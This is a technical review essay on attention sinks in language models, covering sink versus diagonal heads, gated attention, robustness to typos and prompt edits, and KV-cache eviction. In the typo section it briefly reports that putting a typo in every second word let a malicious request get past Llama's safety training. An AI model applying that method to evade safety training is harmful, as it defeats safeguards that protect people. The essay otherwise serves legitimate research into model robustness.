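The assumption that bos has a value of exactly zero is an idealisation, since the sink in LLaMA 3.1 8B contributes about 14% of the attention output. More importantly, a head doesn't have to output zero to stop an edit from spreading, because diagonal attention also stops it. Súkeník and colleagues call this a soft attention switch, as opposed to the hard switch in Proposition 6.1. So the proposition alone can't explain why models use sinks to keep tokens apart.

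### Why don't heads simply attend to themselves?

Some attention heads limit the spread without a sink by putting much of their attention on the diagonal, where each token attends to itself. Súkeník and colleagues counted a head as diagonal if at least 40% of its attention was there. The share was 6% in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B (about 6 of 1,024 heads) and 9.5% in Gemma 7B (about 43 of 448). Few heads in the Llama model lack a sink, so these 6 or so are more than a tenth of those that do.

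The proposed reason why sinks are more common is that they need smaller weights. When two solutions predict equally well, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights. For the product of the query and key matrices, the relevant measure of size is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values.

Suppose a text consists of bos and $T$ other tokens, all with orthogonal directions, and the preferred token needs a score advantage of $\kappa$. A sink requires every query to match the same key, which a matrix can do with a single nonzero singular value of $\kappa\sqrt{T+1}$. Diagonal attention requires every query to match a different key, which takes $T+1$ singular values of size $\kappa$, with a sum of $\kappa(T+1)$.

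With $T = 99$, the sink requires $10\kappa$ and diagonal attention requires $100\kappa$. With 10,000 tokens, they would require $100\kappa$ and $10{,}000\kappa$. A real head couldn't represent the diagonal solution exactly for a long text, because its query-key matrix has no more nonzero singular values than the head has coordinates (128 in Llama 3.1).

This calculation leaves out the rest of the layer. When a token attends to itself, the head also updates that token. If the update is useful, a model with a sink has to produce it in the feed-forward block instead. If it isn't, diagonal attention does harm even where it requires little. Súkeník and colleagues therefore compared the requirements of the whole layer in cases where the update is useful, a choice that favours diagonal attention.

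In the task for their Theorem 7.1, some tokens must double their own vector and the others must add the previous token's vector. The theorem gives an upper limit on the cost of a solution with a sink and a lower limit on the cost of any diagonal solution. For one family of position vectors, the cost grows at most like $\log T$ with a sink and in proportion to $T$ for the best diagonal solution. In single layers trained on this task, doubling the length of texts with more than 100 tokens raised the cost by about 6% with a sink and 92% with diagonal attention.

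Theorem 7.2 covers groups of similar tokens. The tokens in a group share a direction, and each also has an individual component of relative length $\delta$. In diagonal attention, each token attends to itself, so the head must turn small differences between tokens into large score differences. The lower bound on the resources this requires contains the factor $1/\delta^2$, which is 4 for $\delta = 0.5$ and 100 for $\delta = 0.1$. A head that uses a sink doesn't have to distinguish these tokens, and in the trained examples the resources it required stayed the same as the tokens became more alike. But a sink needs more capacity in the feed-forward block, so diagonal attention may require fewer resources when the tokens are easy to distinguish.

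The theorems apply to models that add position vectors to the tokens. Llama and Gemma rotate queries and keys according to position, and Súkeník and colleagues leave a rigorous comparison for such models to future work. The result could be less favourable to sinks, because rotation lets a head attend mostly to its own position without recognising the particular token there. It's also hard to test whether a trained model uses sinks rather than diagonal heads because sinks require smaller weights. An easy first step would be to train the same model with different amounts of weight decay and count the diagonal heads.

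### What gates do in trained models

Qiu and colleagues trained models with about 30 variants of gating, mostly using a 15-billion-parameter model that activates 2.5 billion parameters per token. The table shows seven versions.

| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| One per coordinate of each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
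| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Restricted to values above 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The gates that almost eliminate the sink can all close, they depend on the receiving token, and each head has its own. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that sends the information, so it can't switch a head off for one receiving token and leave it on for another. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate and the gate shared across heads don't reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a drop of about a third.

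Added non-linearity can't explain why the fixed gate lowers perplexity, although the paper gives that explanation. The gate only rescales by a factor that is the same for every input, and the output matrix could absorb that factor. The gated model therefore can't compute anything that the ungated model can't, so the improvement must come from the way the gate changes training.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7B models, where 46.0% of heads had a sink without gating. Gates computed from the current representation reduced this to 4.5% with one gate per coordinate and 6.4% with one per head, but only to 31.2% with a single gate for all heads. Perplexity was 10.1 without gating and between 10.0 and 10.2 with it. Learned gates with fixed values left 41% to 44% of heads with a sink, gates that depended only on position left 41.1%, and a gate based on the token's original embedding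 left 31.1%. The token's identity is therefore somewhat useful for determining when a head should switch off, but context is also needed.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate that depends on the input. This is plausible, and the fixed gates are good evidence for it because they add the same kind of component but don't respond to the input. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out that it is less clear how the gates suppress sinks during training.

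In Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, 53% of the attention goes to tokens other than the first. In the model with one gate per coordinate, 95% does, but the gate multiplies the attention output by only 0.116 on average, so the effective weight is about 0.11. By this rough estimate, the gated model passes about a fifth as much of a perturbation between ordinary tokens as the ungated model does, even though its heads attend to those tokens almost twice as much.

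The estimate could be far off. Gates may be open exactly where a head attends to something relevant, and a product of two averages doesn't capture that. The value and output matrices may also have grown to compensate for the small gates. But the estimate shows that a model without sinks need not mix its tokens more, and that we can't judge from attention maps alone how much a gated model mixes them.

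### Small models and very long texts

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) set out to check whether gating still works in models such as Kimi K3, which accepts a million tokens. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers use gated attention over the whole text. The other 69 are linear layers, which carry a fixed-size summary from token to token and let older content fade.

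Fading can limit the spread without a sink. In Rizwan and colleagues' simplified linear layers, the coordinates of the summary start training with retention factors between about 0.78 and 0.999 per token. After ten tokens, 8% of a change would remain at the lower value and 99% at the higher one. The layer can therefore lose some changes quickly and carry others a long way.

Despite its title, the paper doesn't answer its question. The million-token measurements are only planned, and the completed experiments use models of about a million parameters, trained on 96 tokens and tested on up to 768. Adding a gate lowered the average attention on the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%. But three ungated models that differed only in their random starting point averaged 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5%, so a difference this small means little. The gates also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686 compared with 0.116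 in Qiu and colleagues' model. Rizwan and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive. At most, it suggests that a gate has to learn to close before it can replace a sink.

A clearer result came from a control experiment in which models had to find a value somewhere in the text. Most of the models were also trained to predict every token along the way. Those trained only on the final answer put just 4.9% of their attention on the first token. They found the right value 33.3% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the models with sinks. Neither figure is far above the 25% expected from guessing among the values in the text, so this is weak evidence that sinks are unnecessary for retrieval. The result fits the idea that sinks form because heads must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing useful to add.

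### Suppressing sinks in image models

Another way to test whether sinks matter is to remove them from a trained model. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, did this with Stable Diffusion 3, which generates an image from a written prompt by denoising random noise over many steps. They defined the sink as the token that received the most attention in a given head at a given step, and blocked all attention to it.

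On 553 prompts, blocking the sinks in one middle layer changed the score for how well image and text match by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to +0.0007). Blocking them in three layers made no clear difference to that score either. The images did change, though, and were 0.19 away from the originals on a standard measure of perceptual distance, where 0 means identical.

To find out whether blocking any token would have this effect, Wu and Summa ran a harsher test on 64 images, blocking the same token in every head of the layer. The distance was 0.347 for the most-attended token and 0.053 for a random one, so the sink had about six and a half times the effect. With five blocked tokens, the distances were 0.436 and 0.104. Blocking ten or more of the most-attended tokens also lowered a score that predicts which images people prefer, and lowered it more than blocking random tokens did.

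The larger change more likely occurred because the images lost what the blocked tokens contributed than because sinks hold back mixing in image models too. The most-attended token in that layer received only about 9.5% of the attention on average. Blocking it gives the other tokens about 1.1 times their previous weight, whereas removing a sink with 80% of the attention would give them 5 times as much. More than 99.9% of the blocked tokens came from the written prompt, and Wu and Summa didn't determine whether they were padding or meaningful words.

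The results therefore carry over poorly to language models. Stable Diffusion has no causal mask, so no first token is isolated from the rest, and the most-attended token was almost never the first one. It also revises the entire image at every step, while a language model can't change a word it has already generated. A matching score may also stay the same even if every object in the image has moved. The study does show that a token can receive a lot of attention without being necessary for a particular result, but the tokens it removed may not be sinks in the sense used for language models.

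### Is the sink unnecessary, or only replaceable?

A language model can predict text well without sinks, at least up to 15 billion parameters. It is less clear whether the gate in the gated models now does what the sink did, or whether these models no longer need it done.

The gating experiments favour replacement. A gate that couldn't go below 0.5 left the sink almost unchanged, and it also mattered whether the gate depended on the input. Neither property should matter if heads don't need to switch off. When the gates were free to close, they stayed mostly closed. These results make it quite likely that heads need to switch off at some tokens and not at others, and that models without a gate use a sink for this.

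But a model may need to switch heads off without needing to limit the spread of changes. As with sinks, the reduced spread could be just a side effect.

Running the Shakespeare experiment on gated and ungated models would help answer this question. Qiu and colleagues released pairs of these models, trained with the same data and settings. Both versions predict text well, so comparing them would avoid the main problem with the Gemma experiment. If an edit spread much further in the gated model, which predicts text slightly better, then limiting the spread could hardly be essential to good prediction. If it spread about as far or less, the gate would be limiting the spread, as the sink does in the ungated model.

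The edits should include some that sharply raise a word's attention score, such as a changed name or an added negation. Going by the five-token example, a gate should limit the spread of these edits better than a sink does, at least in early layers. For mild edits, such as changing "greatest" to "best", the two might perform equally well.

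## Do sinks make language models robust to changes in the prompt?

Nobody appears to have tested whether sinks make a model's answers more robust to changes in the prompt. A typo's effect on later tokens fades within about ten tokens, which is consistent with sinks limiting its spread. But models with strong sinks still give many more wrong answers when a prompt contains typos. The evidence is much clearer that many models fail badly if they lose their sink, though that is a different kind of change.

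### Three meanings of robustness

Barbero and colleagues say that sinks make transformers more robust. This could mean that editing a token in the prompt hardly changes the representations of other tokens, that it hardly changes the next-token probabilities, or that the model still gives the same answer. Their theorem and heat maps are only about the representations.

Suppose a prompt ends with "Translate into French: cat", and we replace "cat" with "dog". All the other tokens come before the edit, so their representations don't change. But the model predicts the next token from the last token's representation, so its prediction should still change from "chat" to "chien".

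A very small change in the probabilities can also change the answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the model scores option A 0.02 higher than option B, which gives A a probability of 50.5%. If an edit to the prompt shifts the difference by 0.03 in favour of B, A's probability falls to 49.8%, and a model that always picks the likelier option switches to B. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, offer this as a reason why answers to multiple-choice questions usually depended more on the wording of the instructions than answers to maths problems did.

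Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found a similar gap between representations and answers when they split the same text into tokens in unusual ways, such as "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". As the open model OLMo-2 7B went through training, these splits shifted the last token's representation less and less in every layer they show except the final one, where the shift grew. Only a normalisation separates that layer from the one before it, so part of this contrast may come from how the vectors are scaled. The trained model still wrote different programs for differently split versions of the same task, and it solved some tasks only with an unusual split.

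### How far does a typo spread?

*Latent Undertow* has the best measurements of how far ordinary typos spread. It replaced single letters in 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words with neighbouring letters on the keyboard, using only typos that kept the number of tokens the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the average rotation at the affected token was 43° to 56°. Within about ten tokens, the rotation fell to less than 15% of that, or roughly 6° to 8°.

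The effects of two typos seem to combine much as those of two unrelated changes would, without amplifying each other. In Llama, two typos about 2 tokens apart rotated the tokens that followed about 1.6 times as much as one typo did. When the typos were 15 or 25 tokens apart, the second one caused a new spike, after which the rotation settled at 1.8 to 2.0 times that of the first typo alone. Two equally large changes in unrelated directions would give a factor of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, but the second typo should have a larger effect because it is closer to the tokens that follow. If its effect were 1.5 times as large as the first one's, the factor would be $\sqrt{1 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.8$.

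The decay is consistent with the sink account but doesn't confirm it, because the study didn't vary the sinks. A sink also can't easily explain why the effect fades with distance. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the sink and spreads the rest evenly over the tokens so far. If the typo is the 100th token, it gets a weight of 0.0020 from the next token and 0.0018 from the tenth token after it, almost no decline. A steep drop within ten tokens requires heads that attend more to nearby tokens. A sink could lower the whole curve after the typo, but detecting that would require comparing models with strong and weak sinks.

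The study also gives four examples of how typos affect what Llama writes. A few typos left the response essentially the same for both a harmless and a malicious request. But with a typo in every second word, the malicious request got past the model's safety training. At that density, every later word is close to a typo, so the rapid decay offers little protection.

### Six kinds of corruption

Chan and colleagues measured how a model's output changes as its input text is corrupted more heavily, using 300 Wikipedia passages and six kinds of corruption. The table shows their results for the smallest GPT-2, whose loss on the clean text was 3.92. Output change is the edit distance between the texts the model generates from the clean and corrupted versions of a passage, scaled so that 0 means identical.

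| Corruption | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Output change at 5% | Output change at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The percentages measure different things in different rows. In the first two rows, they are the share of characters changed, and changing 5% of the characters damages about 23% of five-letter words. This is one reason typos look so much worse than random words at 5%.

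The loss figures also overstate how much the corruption disturbs the rest of the text, because they include the loss on the corrupted tokens themselves. For random tokens, we can estimate this effect. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the average loss on a token drawn at random is at least $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$, whatever the model predicts. Replacing 5% of the tokens therefore adds at least $0.05 \times (10.8 - 3.9) \approx 0.34$ to the loss, even if the model predicts all the other tokens as well as before. The observed rise was 0.89, so more than a third of it comes from the random tokens themselves. Measuring how far the disturbance spreads would require computing the loss only on the unchanged tokens.

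When corruption with random characters increases from 30% to 50%, the loss falls from 7.21 to 6.73, while the output change rises from 0.88 to 0.93. The loss probably falls because the text becomes easier to predict, not because the model copes better with corruption. Heavily corrupted text breaks up into single letters and punctuation marks, which are easier to guess than whole words because there are fewer of them.

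The internal measurements give yet another ranking of the corruptions. At 30%, random tokens caused the highest loss, but random characters and typos changed the representations most, according to a measure that compares the overall geometry of two sets of vectors. The rankings disagree partly because typos change the number of tokens, so the measure compares different words with each other. It also treats all tokens alike, while the next prediction may depend on only a few of them. Output change has the opposite problem, since one different word early in the generated text can change everything after it.

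Random corruption is also far from the worst case. In all six models they tested, Chan and colleagues did more damage by using the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens than by inserting random tokens in the same positions.

### Why can a small edit change the answer?

Often the edited word matters to the answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapped neighbouring characters in 10% of the words in school maths problems that four open models had previously solved. When a swap changed a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. In problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, damaging the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 percentage points, while damaging an equally long part of the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

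Attention sinks cannot prevent the errors caused by changing numbers in the prompt, nor should they. Changing 15 to 51 creates a different problem, so the model should use the new number.

An edit can also activate a head that had been attending to the sink. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends to the bos token unless the previous token is an apostrophe. If a word's attention score rises enough, it outweighs the sink's, and typos may well cause such rises. Zhu and colleagues found that tokenizers split misspelled words into unusual fragments, which receive a lot of attention. When 30% of the words had swapped letters, the damaged tokens received 17% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 53% in Qwen3.5-9B.

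But the diverted attention doesn't seem to be the main cause of the wrong answers. Once the analysis accounted for damaged numbers, diverted attention did not predict which answers would become wrong, and damaged fragments in irrelevant sentences attracted attention without doing much harm. Zhu and colleagues also ran the models on corrupted prompts while giving every head its attention scores from the clean prompt, which should also return the sink's share of attention to roughly its clean level. Accuracy fell even further in all four models, though in one the drop could be due to chance. Restoring both the attention and the original words recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the models. So keeping attention where it would normally be doesn't protect the answer if the words there are damaged.

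In another experiment, they weakened the attention to "outlier" tokens, which lowered accuracy on the maths problems by up to 31 points. They conclude that the models need the fragments to reconstruct the intended words. However, they defined outliers by how far a token's representation lies from the average, and the sink's massive activations make it by far the most extreme outlier in most layers. Unless they excluded the first token, the intervention may have mainly removed the sink. Repeating the intervention on clean prompts would show whether the fragments contributed to the drop.

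A small change can also grow during text generation, because the model produces one token at a time and each token becomes input for the next step. If a slight shift in the probabilities makes the model write "subtract" instead of "add", the next step has a different word in its input, which is a larger change than the original shift. A sink may make the first wrong token less likely, but it can't correct that token once the model has produced it.

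Wang and colleagues tried to work out how far a change can carry through a chain of reasoning steps. They treat the prompt as a vector that shifts by $\delta$, and each step as a function of the prompt and the previous step's result. After $K$ steps, the result has moved by at most

$$\lVert \varepsilon_K \rVert \le \Big( A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^K) \Big) \lVert \delta \rVert .$$

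Here $\gamma$, which they assume is below 1, limits how strongly a step passes on a change in the previous result. $C$ limits how strongly the step reacts to a change in the prompt, and $A$ is the first step's largest possible reaction relative to the size of $\delta$. They conclude that longer reasoning lowers this limit, though never to zero.

The formula instead implies that the limit rises with every step, towards $C/(1-\gamma)$. This is because the first step starts from the same state in both cases, so only the prompt differs and $A$ can't be larger than $C$. With $A = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and almost 2 after ten.

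Experiments have given mixed results on whether reasoning makes models more robust to changes in the prompt. Wang and colleagues measured how much a model's answers vary across differently worded instructions, on a scale where 0 means that they always agree. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.366, and a version trained to reason at length scored 0.158. Higher accuracy may explain some of this difference, because the reasoning version solved 65% of the problems instead of 46%, and answers that are always correct always agree. Zhu and colleagues found that keyboard typos lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 14.7 points when it reasoned at length and by 9.3 points when it didn't.

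### What happens when the sink disappears?

Removing the sink, unlike changing a word, affects almost every head at every later token. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the store grows with every token. A program that saves memory by keeping only a window of the most recent keys and values will accidentally discard the sink once the text is longer than the window.

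Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. When the model could attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. When it could attend to the first 4 tokens and the most recent 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first 4 tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so the high perplexity came from losing the sink, not the information in those tokens. Without the sink, the other tokens get more attention weight, and heads that were adding almost nothing add a lot.

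The damage varied enormously between models, as their results on a longer text show.

| Model | Perplexity, no first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

A slower method, which recomputes all the keys and values in the window for every new token, avoids the collapse even though it also discards the original first tokens. This is probably because the model then processes the oldest token in the window as the first token of a text, so that token can become a new sink.

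Training can also make a model more dependent on its sink. Xiao and colleagues trained small models with and without a special sink token at the start of every text. When the first tokens were removed from the window, the ordinary model's perplexity rose from about 18 to 28, while the perplexity of the model trained with the sink token rose to 1,235. The severe losses after removing bos from models always trained with it, such as Gemma 7B, fit this pattern.

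Keeping the first few tokens is now standard. *BellowsKV* (2026) notes that nearly every later method for discarding stored tokens keeps the sink and a window of recent tokens. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, widely used software from Hugging Face and NVIDIA has adopted the approach. Some newer models restrict most of their layers to a short window and, instead of keeping the first tokens, give each head a learned sink in the softmax, as GPT-OSS does. *InfiX-V1* (2026) does this in every layer, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says these sinks let models with mostly windowed layers match or beat models that use full attention throughout.

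The rule matters less for some other models. *ValueDiff* (2026) reports weaker sinks in recent models with gates, learned sinks or normalised queries and keys. Su and colleagues report that removing sink tokens does little harm in diffusion language models, which revise many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right.

These results show that many models can't function without the sink they learned to use. But changing a word in the middle of a prompt leaves the sink in place, so the results don't show that the sink protects a model against edits.

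### Would a stronger sink protect the answers?

A strong sink isn't enough to keep a model's answers stable. Llama 3.1 8B has a sink in over 90% of its heads at a threshold of 0.3, yet Zhu and colleagues found that swapping letters in 10% of the words lowered its instruction-tuned version's accuracy on school maths problems from 69.8% to 42.0%. Inserting filler such as "um" and "you know" didn't lower accuracy, which was 70.9%. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and changed spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

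The drop might have been even larger without a sink. Testing this would require varying the sink's strength and measuring accuracy on prompts with typos, paraphrases or changed formatting. No published study seems to have done this, so the claim that sinks make models robust has not been tested on the models' answers. MIT HAN Lab repeats the claim based on the work of Barbero and colleagues, but adds no new test.

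In the closest experiment, Wang (2026, *Abstention and Noise Filtering*) trained small models that differed only in their attention mechanism. Some had ordinary softmax attention, and others also had a learned sink like the one in GPT-OSS. Wang then disturbed the models' internal activations by adding value vectors from unrelated texts to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. The table shows how much the loss rose. The noise level is relative to the length of a typical value vector.

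| Model size | Noise level | Ordinary attention | With a learned sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 0.4 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| 124M | 1.6 | 4.95 | 3.16 |
| 350M | 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.015 |
| 350M | 1.6 | 5.92 | 5.05 |

The learned sink prevented more than 80% of the damage from moderate noise but much less of the damage from strong noise. In the 124M model, the sink received 31% of the attention and reduced the share on the disturbed values from 36% to 20%. This is good evidence that a sink can make next-token predictions more stable by drawing attention away from disturbed tokens.

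The experiment may still be weak evidence about edited prompts. The ordinary models had a sink on the first token, and the noise probably often disturbed its short value vector. Editing a later word can't change that vector, so the experiment may exaggerate the advantage of the learned sink. The noise also left the keys unchanged, whereas a new word can attract attention through its key. Finally, each result comes from a single trained model.

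*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) connects sinks to accuracy after changes to a model's weights rather than its prompt. Language models often become worse at following exact instructions when developers train them further to handle images. In six cases, the strength of the sink in the original model predicted the size of this loss, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The two models that started with the strongest sink lost at most 5.4 points on a test of instruction following, while the others lost between 7.9 and 18.7.

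However, the six cases involve only four original models, which differ in much more than their sinks. Qwen3-8B, which has the strongest sink, also normalises the queries and keys in each head. When Choi and colleagues added this normalisation to another model after its original training, it didn't provide the same protection. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the sink itself prevents the loss.

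A direct test would take fairly little compute. Qiu and colleagues released matching models with and without gates, and the gated ones have almost no sink. One could give both versions the same 1,000 maths problems, clean and with swapped letters, filler or new wording, and compare how many correct answers each version loses. If about 30% of the answers become wrong, the difference would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the test could detect a gap of 5 points. Since a gate can also limit the spread of perturbations, the test would ideally include a model with a weakened sink and no gate. That model would have to remain about as accurate as the original on clean prompts.

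### Practical advice

Anyone who runs a model directly should check that the input has the special tokens the model expects. Gemma's documentation says that bos should appear exactly once, at the beginning, and that forgetting special tokens can significantly reduce quality. It is easy to forget bos when switching between models, because some tokenizers add it automatically and others don't. It is also easy to add it twice if both the chat template and the tokenizer insert it. There is no good evidence that extra bos tokens or filler at the start of a prompt make the answers of ordinary transformers more stable.

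Software that discards old tokens should keep the first four or so, unless the model has a built-in sink and works well without them. Testing this requires text longer than the window, because the problem doesn't appear until the text exceeds the window.

People who only write prompts usually can't affect the sink, and they don't need to worry much about filler words. Checking the numbers, names and negations is more useful, since a mistake there can change the question. Automatic correction isn't a safe substitute. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy in one condition but lowered accuracy further in two of the other three. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to repair the prompt reduced its accuracy on yes/no questions about a passage from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

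If an answer is important, it helps to ask the question in several wordings and compare the answers. If they differ, the answer depends on the wording, though answers that agree can still be wrong.
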